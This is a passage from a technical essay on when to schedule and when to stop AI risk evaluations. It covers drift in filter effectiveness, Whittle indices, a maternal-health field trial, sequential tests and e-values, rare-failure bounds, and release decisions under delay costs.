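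The true net benefits then drift as random walks, with each month adding an independent random change with a mean of zero. The monthly change has a standard deviation of $5 million for malware and $2.5 million for fraud. Variances of independent changes add, so after t months the variance is 50 + 25t for malware and 50 + 6.25t for fraud. The table gives the value of a new 16-run study for the decision that follows it, using the same formula as before.

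| Months since the last study | Standard deviation, malware | Value of a new study, malware | Standard deviation, fraud | Value of a new study, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.1 million | $9,600 | $7.1 million | $9,600 |
| 2 | $10.0 million | $251,000 | $7.9 million | $37,400 |
| 4 | $12.2 million | $712,000 | $8.7 million | $88,600 |
| 8 | $15.8 million | $1,760,000 | $10.0 million | $251,000 |

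Drift undoes everything the institute learned about the malware filter in two months, and everything it learned about the fraud filter in eight. If a study costs $152,000, the price of 16 PaperBench evaluations, a new one is worth paying for after about six weeks for malware and six months for fraud. Retesting everything every six months would suit the fraud filter but leave the malware filter untested for far too long.

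The right interval also depends on the stakes and on how far the estimate is from the threshold. If both estimates were minus $20 million, the institute could wait five and a half months for malware and almost two years for fraud. If every dollar amount except the cost of a study were twice as large, the waits would shrink to about four weeks for malware and three and a half months for fraud. If the last study had left an estimate at exactly zero, repeating it immediately would be worth $1.6 million. The institute therefore can't schedule the next test until it has seen the result of the last one.

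These values count only the next decision. A fraud result also stays useful for longer, because the fraud filter changes more slowly, and the Whittle index takes this into account. *Scheduling Kalman Filters in Continuous Time* (Le Ny, Feron and Dahleh, 2008) derives the index for an evaluator who wants to keep estimates of several drifting quantities accurate, with a loss proportional to the variance of each estimate. It also proves that such quantities are always indexable when all measuring instruments are identical.

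For a random walk, a short calculation gives the same formula. Let Σ be the variance of the estimate, W the variance that drift adds each month, and R the variance of the error in one run, which is 1,600 here. One run reduces Σ by about Σ²/R, so it takes RW/Σ² runs a month to hold Σ steady. If each unit of variance costs T a month and each run costs λ, the total monthly cost is

TΣ + λRW/Σ².

This is lowest when λ = TΣ³/(2RW), which is the Whittle index. (Le Ny and colleagues give another formula for when Σ is so low that even non-stop testing could not hold it there.)

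W is in the denominator, so if the two estimates are equally uncertain, the fraud filter has four times the index of the malware filter. The institute should test the fraud filter first because the result will stay useful for longer. Over time, the malware filter should still get more runs because its uncertainty comes back faster. The best number of runs is proportional to the cube root of W, so four times the drift variance justifies only about 1.6 times as many runs. The best number is also proportional to T to the power of two-thirds, so if errors about malware became eight times as serious, the malware filter should get four times as many runs as before.

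With 16 runs a month and equal stakes, the institute should do about ten on malware and six on fraud. The two variances then add up to 104. One-step allocation always tests the more uncertain filter, so it does about 13 runs on malware and three on fraud, and the variances add up to 112. An even split gives 106, so in this case a crude schedule is almost as good as the ten-six split.

When accuracy is the only goal, the institute can also set its test schedule in advance, because the variance of an estimate depends on when the runs happen and not on their results. Le Ny and colleagues show that repeating a fixed cycle of tests can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance if the evaluator can switch between candidates quickly and without penalty. An institute that has to compare each estimate with a threshold can't set its schedule in advance, because a surprising result may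 mean the next test should happen sooner.

### A field trial with 23,003 mothers

Most evidence for the Whittle index comes from theory and simulation, but Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) tested it in a randomised trial, reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated weekly voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. A phone call from a health worker can get a woman listening again, but the charity can call only a small fraction of the women each week. The problem is restless because women also stop and start listening without a call.

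The researchers counted a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. To use the index, they needed the probability that she would be engaged next week, with and without a call. No single woman's history was long enough to estimate these probabilities, so they sorted 4,238 earlier participants by behaviour into 40 groups and matched each new participant to a group by age, income, education and other details. With 40 groups and two states (engaged or not), they had to calculate only 80 indices, which the charity could look up each week.

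The trial started in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the women to three groups of about 7,668. One group received the usual service, in which women could request a call but the charity did not initiate any. In each of the other two groups, health workers called an average of 225 women a week. The Whittle index determined who was called in one group, and date of enrolment determined it in the other. The callers did not know which group a woman was in.

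To measure lost engagement, the researchers counted how many fewer women were engaged each week than at the start, then added up these weekly drops. The total was 1,944 with the usual service. Calls in order of enrolment prevented 101 drops, or one for every 16 calls, while calls chosen by index prevented 622, or one for every two and a half calls. The index group had 32.0% fewer drops than the usual-service group (p = 0.044) and 28.3% fewer than the enrolment-order group (p = 0.098).

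Mate and colleagues describe both differences as statistically significant, but the second is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The second comparison is also more important, because both groups received the same number of calls. Part of the difference may be because all the first week's calls in the index group went to women who were not engaged, compared with 64% in the enrolment group. The trial had no group in which health workers called disengaged women at random, so we can't tell how much the index adds to that simple rule.

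In a separate simulation, Mate and colleagues compared the index with a one-step rule that maximises engagement in the following week. Some of the simulated women came back on their own after missing messages, while others were likely to drop out for good unless someone called. The index did well throughout, but the one-step rule did worse than calling women at random because it ignored what would happen later to the second group.

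The programme has continued to use the method. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes further field tests in January and May 2022, the second with 15,000 women and 175 calls a week. Each test used data from the previous one to re-estimate how women respond to calls. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports improvements in the mothers' health behaviours, which matter more than whether they listen to messages.

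### Estimating how fast AI risks change

ARMMAN had thousands of similar women to learn from, while an AI institute may have results from only a few successive models. Five observed changes give only a very rough estimate of the drift variance. The true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate (a 95% interval, assuming normally distributed changes). The number of runs is less sensitive to this error because it depends on the cube root of the variance, so the right number would be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the calculated one.

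A random walk is also the wrong model if a risk has a trend. As AI systems become more capable, the harm that a malware filter could prevent will tend to increase. Suppose the filter's net benefit rises by $2 million a month on average, on top of the random changes. Four months after the last study, the estimate has risen to minus $2 million without any new evidence, and a new study is worth $2.9 million, compared with $712,000 without the trend. The value of a study peaks at $4.2 million after five months, when the estimate reaches zero, and then falls. The institute should therefore schedule its next study for around the time when it expects the estimate to reach zero, even if the last result was reassuring.

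Uncertainty about the trend makes long gaps between tests more dangerous. If the institute knows the fraud filter's monthly trend to within a standard deviation of $1 million, this uncertainty adds t² to the variance after t months, compared with 6.25t from the random walk. It contributes less than the random walk for the first six months, but almost twice as much after a year.

AI systems also change in jumps. A developer's new release can add several months' worth of uncertainty in a day, and a testing schedule not tied to releases may leave the new model untested for months. But an institute that retests only after a release will miss other changes, such as the improved supporting software in the Project Naptime case. A sensible rule is to recalculate the value of each test after every release and after a set time without one.

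### Testing the shared trend first

Whittle's method assumes that candidates change independently. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a new model can make every risk question urgent at once. The changes then don't cancel out, however many questions there are, and a limit that holds on average can be far exceeded in the weeks when testing matters most. Niño-Mora describes a model by Brown and Zhang in which outside conditions affect every project. In that model, Whittle's kind of relaxation does not lead to an optimal policy as the number of projects grows, but one that tracks the outside conditions does. For an institute, tracking those conditions would mean saving staff time and money for major releases instead of spending the same amount every month.

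The institute can also measure the shared part of the change directly. Suppose four filters each drift as much as the malware filter, and their monthly changes have a correlation of 0.8. Each month adds a variance of 25 to each filter, with 20 from a trend common to all four and 5 specific to that filter. Six months without testing add a total variance of 600 across the four filters. Measuring the common trend precisely, perhaps with broad capability benchmarks, would reduce this to 120. A 16-run study of one filter would reduce it only to 337.

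The broad test has this advantage only if it is precise or cheap. If its error were as large as that of the 16-run study, it would reduce the total to 338, which is no better than studying one filter. Automated benchmarks are often cheap, and many of their scores are already public. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few known scores can help predict the others.

Measuring the common trend also brings the problem closer to the one Whittle solved, because the remaining changes are specific to each filter and therefore independent. These changes are also slower, so if broad tests track the common trend and the malware estimate stays at minus $10 million, the institute can wait about seven months before repeating its malware study, instead of six weeks. If the broad tests instead raise the estimate to minus $2 million after one month, a malware study is worth $940,000 and the institute should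 do it immediately. So after each release, the institute would run the broad tests first, update all its estimates, and then study the filters whose remaining uncertainty is most valuable to reduce.

However, this schedule relies heavily on the assumed correlation. If a developer trains a model specially for hacking, its general scores may barely change, and the institute would see no reason to bring its malware study forward. The institute can reduce this risk by setting a maximum gap between direct studies of each filter, and by shortening the gap whenever a direct result is far from what the broad tests predicted.

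## Stopping an evaluation once its result is settled

When the institute studies a filter, it can fix the number of runs in advance or stop as soon as the results are clear. In many evaluations of language models, a run is one response to one test prompt, and a grader scores the response as a pass or a failure. Evaluators often plan thousands of runs, and the later ones may add little information. Stopping early can save most of the cost, but the evaluator then has to interpret the results differently.

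### Why repeated checking misleads

Suppose a malware filter blocks exactly 50% of harmful requests, and the institute wants to know whether the filter's rate differs from 50%. If the institute does 1,000 runs and then calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the interval has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding 50%.

Now suppose the institute calculates the interval after every 100 runs and stops the first time it excludes 50%. The chance of a wrong conclusion rises to about 19%, because the average has ten chances to land far enough from 50% by luck. In a longer evaluation with 100 checks, the chance would be about 37%. If the institute continued forever, it would be certain to exclude the true rate eventually, because the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and random swings in the average sooner or later exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

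Stopping at a favourable moment also exaggerates the estimate. After 100 runs, the interval excludes 50% only if the filter has blocked about 60 or more requests, or about 40 or fewer. An evaluation that stops at this first check therefore gives an estimate at least ten percentage points from the true rate of 50%.

### Intervals that allow for checking

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and widen every interval. In a method statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, an evaluator who plans ten checks uses 2.56 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. This makes the intervals 30% wider and brings the chance that any of them excludes the true rate back to 5%.

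Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this method to 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when a model's interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the runs. The method assumes that runs are independent and that averages are roughly normally distributed. For simplicity, the paper omits the correction needed when comparing many pairs of models, although 206 models form 21,115 pairs.

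An evaluator who doesn't want to decide in advance when to check the results can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. That guarantee holds even if the evaluator checks after every run and stops for any reason.

The institute can construct a confidence sequence by imagining a bet against a claim, such as the claim that the filter blocks no more than half of harmful requests. It starts with an imaginary $1, which it multiplies by 1.2 whenever the filter blocks a request and by 0.8 whenever the filter misses one. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the bet makes no profit on average, whatever stopping rule the institute uses.

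The money at any point is an e-value, a number that can't be negative and has an average of at most 1 if the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise someone who always stopped betting at $20 would have more than $1 on average. The institute can therefore check the money after every run and reject the claim when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

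If the filter really blocks 60%, this takes about 150 runs on average. A single test with the same 5% risk of error, done after 150 runs, would miss the difference about one time in five. If the filter blocks 50% or less, the bet will probably never reach $20, so the institute also needs a limit on the number of runs.

A confidence sequence contains all the rates that such bets have not yet ruled out. For runs that pass or fail, one standard formula for a 95% sequence is

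average ± √((n + ρ) ln((n + ρ)/(0.0025ρ)))/(2n),

where the evaluator chooses ρ in advance. Setting ρ to 126 makes the interval narrowest at about 1,000 runs, when it is ±4.8 points. The ordinary interval is then ±3.1 points, and Pocock's interval for ten checks is ±4.0. Narrowing the confidence sequence to ±3.1 points would take about 2,500 runs. An evaluator who can plan a few checks in advance therefore saves runs by doing so.

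### What a Bayesian posterior guarantees

A posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the results, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. Statisticians call this the Stopping Rule Principle, and Pilditch gives it as a key reason for using Bayesian methods to decide when to stop. However, a posterior's guarantee holds on average over the prior, so it can fail if the prior is wrong.

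Suppose half of all filters block 50% of harmful requests and the other half block 60%. The institute stops testing a filter when it is 95% sure that the filter is one of the better ones. With even prior odds, this happens when the money in the bet above reaches $19, because that amount is also the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. At most 5% of the filters the institute approves this way are the worse kind, however often it checks.

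If only 5% of filters are the better kind but the institute assumes that half are, about half of its approvals are wrong. If it checked only once, after 150 runs, with the same prior and the same 95% standard, about a quarter would be wrong. Repeated checking therefore makes a bad prior more harmful. The e-value doesn't depend on the prior, and whatever the mix of filters, at most one in 20 of the worse kind ever reaches $20.

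A posterior also depends on the statistical model. In Pilditch's simulations with fixed numbers of runs, the intervals were too narrow even without early stopping. They contained the true average only about 80% of the time, when they should have done so 94% of the time.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise

Pilditch's software, optstop, groups runs by model and task. By default, it stops testing a group when the 97% credible interval is narrower than five percentage points. It can also stop repeating a single prompt once its result is precise enough.

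Some groups would need too many runs to reach this target, so optstop has a fallback stabilisation rule. This rule fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is nearly flat, unless the widths have begun to fall faster.

Another rule makes optstop more cautious when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts has the ability, and a short test could easily miss it.

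Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 prompts, each run ten times. The software completed all the runs but recorded when it would have stopped, so the early-stopping score and the full score came from the same set of responses.

Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early score differed from the full score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Savings were largest for evaluations with continuous scores, which needed only 54 to 142 runs because a continuous score gives more information per run than a pass or a failure.

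A small absolute error can still matter when the rate is low. In the hardest setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. The early score was off by about 0.6 percentage points, or an eighth of the rate. An interval from 2.5% to 7.5% would just meet the precision target, although its upper end is three times its lower end. An evaluator measuring a rare dangerous ability may need a precision target set relative to the rate.

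The stopping point can also depend on the order of the prompts. When Pilditch replayed the results in shuffled orders, the savings for ratings rose from 57–92% to about 96–97%. He recommends randomising the order, which the evaluation software that optstop works with doesn't do by default.

None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1%, so they didn't test the caution rule. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the rule, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the rule, it stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying the width by ten or fifty instead of five used most of the 2,000 available runs and added little accuracy.

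This test applied the caution rule to estimated rates below 10%, but the default cutoff is 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was above 1%, so the test doesn't show that the default settings would have prevented the early stop.

The caution rule for scores near zero has no counterpart for scores near 100%. An evaluator who counts each blocked request as a success therefore applies no extra caution to a filter that blocks 99.9% of them, even though its rare failures are what matter. Counting the failures instead would put the rate near zero, where the rule applies.

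### Choosing the next prompt

An evaluator can also save runs by choosing which prompt to repeat next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 90%. It gives each prompt its own prior and updates that prior after every run on the prompt.

Let γ be the probability that a prompt's true pass rate is below the threshold. The variance of the estimated count is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. A prompt contributes most when γ is one half and almost nothing when γ is near 0 or 1. For each prompt, the method calculates how much one more run would reduce γ(1 − γ) on average, then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

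This is one-step allocation, with variance in place of the value of a decision. It partly avoids the problem of worthless first runs, because any result that moves γ counts as progress even if it couldn't change a decision. An unsettled prompt therefore never has a score of exactly zero.

On two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated environment) and GAIA, Kher and colleagues found that the method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than running every prompt equally often. On GAIA, the average error in the count fell to half a question after eight runs per question, compared with fourteen for equal allocation. These errors are relative to the estimate from all collected responses, since nobody knows the true pass rates.

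The method gained nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts that a model should refuse. The threshold was a refusal rate of 95%, and the model refused most prompts almost every time. If the prior is uniform, so that all refusal rates are equally likely at first, then after ten refusals in ten runs there is still a 57% chance that the true rate is below 95%. It takes 58 refusals in a row to reduce this chance to 5%. Most prompts therefore needed dozens of runs, and the method spread its budget over them much as equal allocation does.

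With a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals in a row are enough to settle the result. After ten refusals in ten runs, the chance that a prompt's true refusal rate is below 80% is 9%. After eight refusals in ten runs, it is 62%. The method can then use further runs on the second prompt instead of the first. At thresholds of 80% or lower, Kher and colleagues report savings of 54% to 84% on the same benchmark.

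Choosing prompts this way makes the overall pass rate misleading. Suppose one prompt always passes and gets 10 runs, while another passes half the time and gets 90. About 55 of the 100 runs will pass, although the average pass rate of the two prompts is 75%. The evaluator has to calculate a rate for each prompt and then average the rates.

### How far the savings generalise

Ling and colleagues classify 15 of the 119 papers in their survey as mainly about when to stop or make a decision, and another 21 as mainly about which item to test next. They conclude that no fraction of a benchmark is safe to skip in every case. The savings depend on how clear the answer is, and comparing two close models may take almost the whole benchmark. If the completed runs can't separate two models, the evaluator should leave the comparison unresolved.

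The survey also says that stopping early is reliable only if the stopping rule remains valid when results are checked repeatedly. Some methods, such as CELEUS, meet this requirement. CELEUS uses e-values to stop at a chosen precision. Testing in stages can take longer because each stage has to wait for the previous results. Evaluators also need complete records of which tests each model took so that others can reproduce the result.

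There is less evidence about AI risks. The survey's catalogue labels only one of the 36 papers in these two groups as a safety evaluation. A method that works well on mathematics questions may stop too early when the aim is to detect a rare failure.

### Rare failures

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with no observed failures at the 95% confidence level. For small p, the answer is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

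The institute needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Those runs would cost about $55,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price of a little under $2 an attempt, and $285 million at PaperBench's price of $9,500 per evaluation.

If one run fails, the institute needs about 47,400 runs in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim. But it can't simply extend the test after seeing the failure, because that gives the system a second way to pass. Suppose the institute plans to pass a system after 30,000 runs without a failure, or, if exactly one of those runs fails, to continue to 47,400 and pass it if there are no more failures. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

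A rule that stops testing when the interval is narrow can end the test before rare failures appear. With a uniform prior and no failures, the 97% credible interval is narrower than five percentage points after 68 runs. A system that fails once in 100 runs on average has a 50% chance of completing those 68 runs without failing. If the interval had to be narrower than one percentage point, the test would end after 348 runs without a failure, and a system that fails once in 10,000 runs on average would have a 97% chance of completing them all without failing.

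Pilditch's model can't confirm a rate this low. To keep the calculation stable, it assumes that the success rate on every prompt is between 0.25% and 99.75%, so its estimated failure rate never falls below 1 in 400, however many runs are clean.

The rule of three also requires independent runs that represent actual use. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Running 3,000 different prompts ten times each gives 30,000 results but only 3,000 chances to find a prompt that causes failure. If no run fails, the test therefore shows only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts cause failure.

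An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can use fewer runs. If failures occur only when users encode their requests, and 1% of requests are encoded, then an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 1 in 100 among encoded requests. About 300 runs on encoded requests without a failure would then be enough. This saving depends on the assumption that no failures occur elsewhere, which those runs would not test.

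An average can also hide a prompt on which the model often fails. On JailbreakBench, the model refused most harmful prompts more than 95% of the time, but Kher and colleagues found a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that prompt would succeed on almost every attempt. An evaluation that stopped once the average refusal rate was estimated precisely could miss such a prompt, because one prompt in a hundred hardly changes the average.

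### Precision and the value of more runs

Arviv and colleagues distinguish between stopping when an interval is narrow and stopping when it lies entirely on one side of a threshold, because a precise estimate doesn't always settle a decision and isn't always needed to settle one. Suppose the institute will add a filter only if it blocks more than 45% of harmful requests. After about 60 runs, one filter's interval is 70% to 90%. This is four times as wide as optstop's target, but the institute can stop because the whole interval is above 45%.

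Another filter has an interval from 44% to 48% after about 2,400 runs. Optstop's default rule would already have ended the evaluation, although the institute still doesn't know whether the filter meets the threshold. If the true rate is 46%, narrowing an ordinary interval to one percentage point either side would take about 9,500 runs, and more if the institute checks the results repeatedly.

Those extra runs may not be worth buying, because a mistake about a filter so close to the threshold costs little. Suppose the institute estimates a filter's net benefit at minus $500,000, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The 95% interval is only about $4 million wide but includes zero, and perfect information would be worth $198,000. With the running example's error of $40 million per run, 16 more runs would be worth less than a cent in total, while 600 would be worth about $47,000, or $79 each.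 That is the highest average value for any number of runs, so the institute should stop testing this filter if a run costs more than $79.

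## Stopping tests to decide on deployment

While testers examine a new AI system, its developer can release it, withhold it, or wait for more results. Waiting has a delay cost, which is the loss for each unit of time that testing postpones the final decision. Until a safe system is released, it earns nothing and its users go without it. A stopping rule based only on precision ignores this cost, so a developer can't use it to decide whether another week of testing is worth the delay.

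### Wald's sequential test

The first theory of when to stop came from weapons testing. During the Second World War, the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. *A Problem that stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Wallis's account of a navy captain, Garret Schyler, who objected that fixed-length tests could be wasteful, because an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was obviously better or worse than the old one. Friedman and Wallis couldn't solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

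Wald's test compares two hypotheses, for example that a malware filter blocks 50% of harmful requests or that it blocks 60%. The evaluator tracks the likelihood ratio of 60% to 50%, which equals the money in the previous section's imaginary bet. Unlike that bet, Wald's test also has a lower boundary. Let α be the acceptable chance of concluding 60% when the truth is 50%, and β the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake. The evaluator concludes 60% when the ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α, concludes 50% when it falls to about β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues testing.

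If both error rates are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The test then takes about 130 runs on average under either hypothesis, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 265. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates takes fewer runs on average under either hypothesis.

### Two boundaries with testing in between

Wald's test requires the evaluator to choose the error rates. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead start from the costs of wrong decisions and of sampling. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* notes that they worked backwards from the last decision, a method that anticipated Bellman's dynamic programming.

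Let p be the probability that a system is harmful. Releasing it has an expected loss of p times the harm, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the forgone benefit. Any fixed plan that starts with at least one more run has an expected loss of p times its loss if the system is harmful, plus (1 − p) times its loss if the system is safe, which is a straight line in p. The lowest expected loss from further testing at each p is the minimum of these lines, so it is a concave function of p.

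The curve for testing minus the straight line for releasing is concave, so it can be above zero, where releasing beats testing, only over a single interval. That interval starts at 0 because at p = 0 releasing loses nothing, while another run has a cost. By the same argument, the probabilities at which withholding beats testing form a single interval ending at 1. If there is a gap between the two intervals, the developer should keep testing there.

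If runs are independent and cost the same, the developer faces the same problem after every run, with only p changed. The two boundaries therefore stay fixed throughout the test. Blackwell and colleagues give explicit solutions for this case.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is harmful. Releasing a harmful system loses $20 million, and withholding a safe one forgoes $5 million, so releasing and withholding both have an expected loss of $4 million. A test run comes out positive 70% of the time if the system is harmful and 30% of the time if it is safe. Each result moves the chance of harm up or down one step, for example from 20% to 37% after a positive result or to 10% after a negative one. The table shows the best steps to stop at for different delay costs.

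| Delay cost per run | Release when the chance of harm falls to | Withhold when it rises to | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.15% | 99.5% | 16 |
| $100,000 | 1.9% | 88% | 7 |
| $500,000 | 10% | 58% | 2 |
| Above $1.6 million | Decide at once | Decide at once | 0 |

As the delay cost rises, the boundaries move closer together until no testing is worthwhile. At $100,000 per run, the policy's total expected loss, including the delay cost, is $1.2 million, compared with $4 million for deciding immediately.

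A deadline has a similar effect. When only one run is left, its result can change the decision only if the chance of harm is between about 10% and 37%. A developer that puts the chance at 5% should therefore release the system. Without the deadline, the same developer should keep testing if the delay costs $100,000.

Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, drop the assumption that the evaluator does one run at a time. They argue that an impatient evaluator working in real time should test faster as testing proceeds.

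### Looking further than the next run

In the running example, suppose each run on the malware filter delays the final decision at a cost of $10,000. The first run is worth about $10, so a one-step rule stops before testing begins. But 16 runs cost $160,000 and are worth about $251,000, for a net value of $91,000. If the institute has no set budget, the best fixed-length study has about 27 runs and a net value of $121,000.

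The institute can do better by checking the results partway through. Suppose it does eight runs, then 32 more only if the posterior mean is within $7.6 million of zero. It continues about a third of the time and uses 19 runs on average. This plan is worth about $248,000 after delay costs, twice as much as the best fixed study. Most of the time, the filter looks bad enough after eight runs that the institute stops testing rather than pay for more delay.

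In *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach*, Chick and Frazier (2009) measure how much a one-step rule can lose. They simulate a million problems in which an analyst compares one uncertain system with an alternative worth zero. Each run costs $1 and has an error of $100,000, and the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10,000.

The one-step rule stopped after 11 runs on average and earned $1,474, compared with 322 runs and $3,405 for the best rule. The first run is valuable here because the prior mean is exactly at the threshold. After a few runs, the estimate has usually moved far enough from the threshold that one more run isn't worth its $1 cost, even though a longer series would still be worth its total cost.

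A simple improvement uses KG(*), the score based on the best average value of a further study. The analyst continues testing if some number of further runs would be worth more than they cost. In the same simulation, this rule stopped after 137 runs on average and earned 5% less than the best rule.

For the best rule, Chick and Frazier treat the results as a continuous stream and solve the problem once in standard units. Let c be the cost of a run, σ its error, and t the number of runs so far plus the number that the prior is worth (16 in the running example). The analyst should continue while the estimate is closer to the threshold than

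c^(1/3) σ^(2/3) b(σ^(2/3)/(c^(2/3) t)),

where b is a function that the computer tabulates in advance. For inputs between 3 and 40, b(x) is close to 0.7 √x ln x. The table applies an approximation of this kind to the malware filter.

| Runs completed | Continue if within this distance of zero, at $1,000 per run | At $10,000 per run | At $100,000 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $29 million | $19 million | $9 million |
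| 16 | $18 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| 64 | $8 million | $4 million | $0.6 million |

The filter's estimated net benefit starts at minus $10 million, so the institute should test it if a run costs $1,000 or $10,000, but not if a run costs $100,000. These boundaries narrow as testing proceeds, unlike those in the harmful-or-safe example, because the net benefit can take any value and later runs move the estimate less. The true boundaries are slightly closer to zero when tests come in separate runs instead of a continuous stream.

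The best rule also tests some filters that KG(*) would reject. If the prior mean were minus $15 million, no study with a fixed number of runs would be worth more than about $3,300 per run, so KG(*) would stop at once when a run costs $10,000. The best rule would start testing, because the institute can stop after a run or two if the results are poor.

A deadline can also make a study not worth starting. At $10,000 per run, a fixed-size study of the malware filter is worth its cost only if the institute can do at least seven runs. If each run took two days, seven would take two weeks, so outside testers with less than two weeks of access should not begin a fixed-size study. A study that can stop early is worth starting even with slightly less time.

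### Delay costs that depend on the product's value

A constant cost per run is a simplification, since delaying a valuable product costs more than delaying a marginal one. *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems* (Chick and Gans, 2007) therefore models delay by discounting the project's future value. In one example, computing is free, the discount rate is 10% a year, and each run takes 20 minutes and has an error of $10 million.

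If the average result is $10 million, the manager should stop after 14 runs, or less than five hours. If it is $1 million, the manager should continue to 663 runs, or about nine days. The more valuable project needs less testing, but the evidence for it is stronger when testing stops. Its average is then 3.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 2.6 for the other project.

When discounting is the only penalty for delay, there is no lower boundary at which to abandon a project. A manager can keep testing an unpromising project forever, because postponing a project with no value loses nothing. But a developer who keeps testing a weak product usually does lose something, because the testers could be working on something else.

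The same calculation helps decide whether to build a test. Chick and Gans compare acting immediately with paying to develop the test, waiting until it is ready, and then having the option to use it. The two-stage plan for the malware filter has a net value of $248,000, so building the test is worth spending up to that amount if it causes no further delay.

### Results that arrive late

If delay is the only cost, the institute can avoid most of it by doing many runs at once. Sixteen simultaneous runs on the malware filter take as long as one run, so they cost $10,000 in delay and have a net value of $241,000. But the institute then has to start every run before it sees any results.

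Even when runs start one after another, several may be unfinished when the evaluator considers stopping. *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) addresses this problem for clinical trials. In the model, researchers start recruiting patients before any results arrive. Once results begin to arrive, they update their estimate while they keep recruiting. After they stop recruiting, they wait for the remaining results before choosing a treatment.

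Researchers deciding whether to recruit more patients have to count the results still to come. The same applies to AI evaluations. Suppose the institute has eight results on the malware filter, eight unfinished runs, and a posterior mean of $3 million. If it ignored the unfinished runs, it would value eight more runs at about $550,000. But the unfinished runs will already provide that value, and another eight would add about $349,000.

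The best plan depends on how far the prior mean is from the threshold. If it is far, there should be no trial. If it is closer, the researchers should run a trial of fixed size and stop recruiting before any results arrive. If it is closer still, they should keep recruiting until results arrive, then use them to decide when to stop. In an example with a one-year delay and 1,000 pairs of patients recruited each year, each plan was best for some prior means. With half the delay, a fixed-size trial was never best.

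Chick and colleagues also apply the model to a trial of heart stents, which recruited 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed them for a year. Recruitment ended before the one-year outcomes began to arrive, so the researchers could not have used those outcomes to stop recruiting early. An AI evaluation has the same problem if expert graders take a month to score results and the testers have access to the model for only two weeks.

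### When release cannot be undone

A developer can always release a system later, but may not be able to withdraw it once it is released. For instance, if anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't recall every copy. Waiting then has an option value, which is the benefit of being able to decide after more evidence arrives.

Suppose a system is safe with 90% probability, and releasing it would then earn the developer $20 million. Otherwise it is harmful, and releasing it would lose $100 million. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × $100 million, or $8 million. A month of testing would reveal whether the system is harmful, but the delay would cost $1 million. Since the developer would then release the system only if it is safe, testing first has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 million − $1 million, or $17 million. The developer should therefore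 test first, even though releasing now has a positive expected value.

Now suppose that a month of use reveals whether the system is harmful, that a harmful system does only $5 million of damage in that month, and that the developer can then withdraw it. Releasing now is then worth $17.5 million, slightly more than testing first. If a month of use has only a 50% chance of revealing the harm, and harm missed in that month leads to the full $100 million loss, releasing now is worth only $12.75 million. A developer who relies on withdrawal therefore needs to be able to detect harm quickly as well as switch the system off.

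Developers can also use a pilot release to learn from use. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019) models a firm that can expand, continue or abandon a pilot project. The firm should expand the project when its estimated probability of success reaches an upper boundary and abandon it when the probability reaches a lower one.

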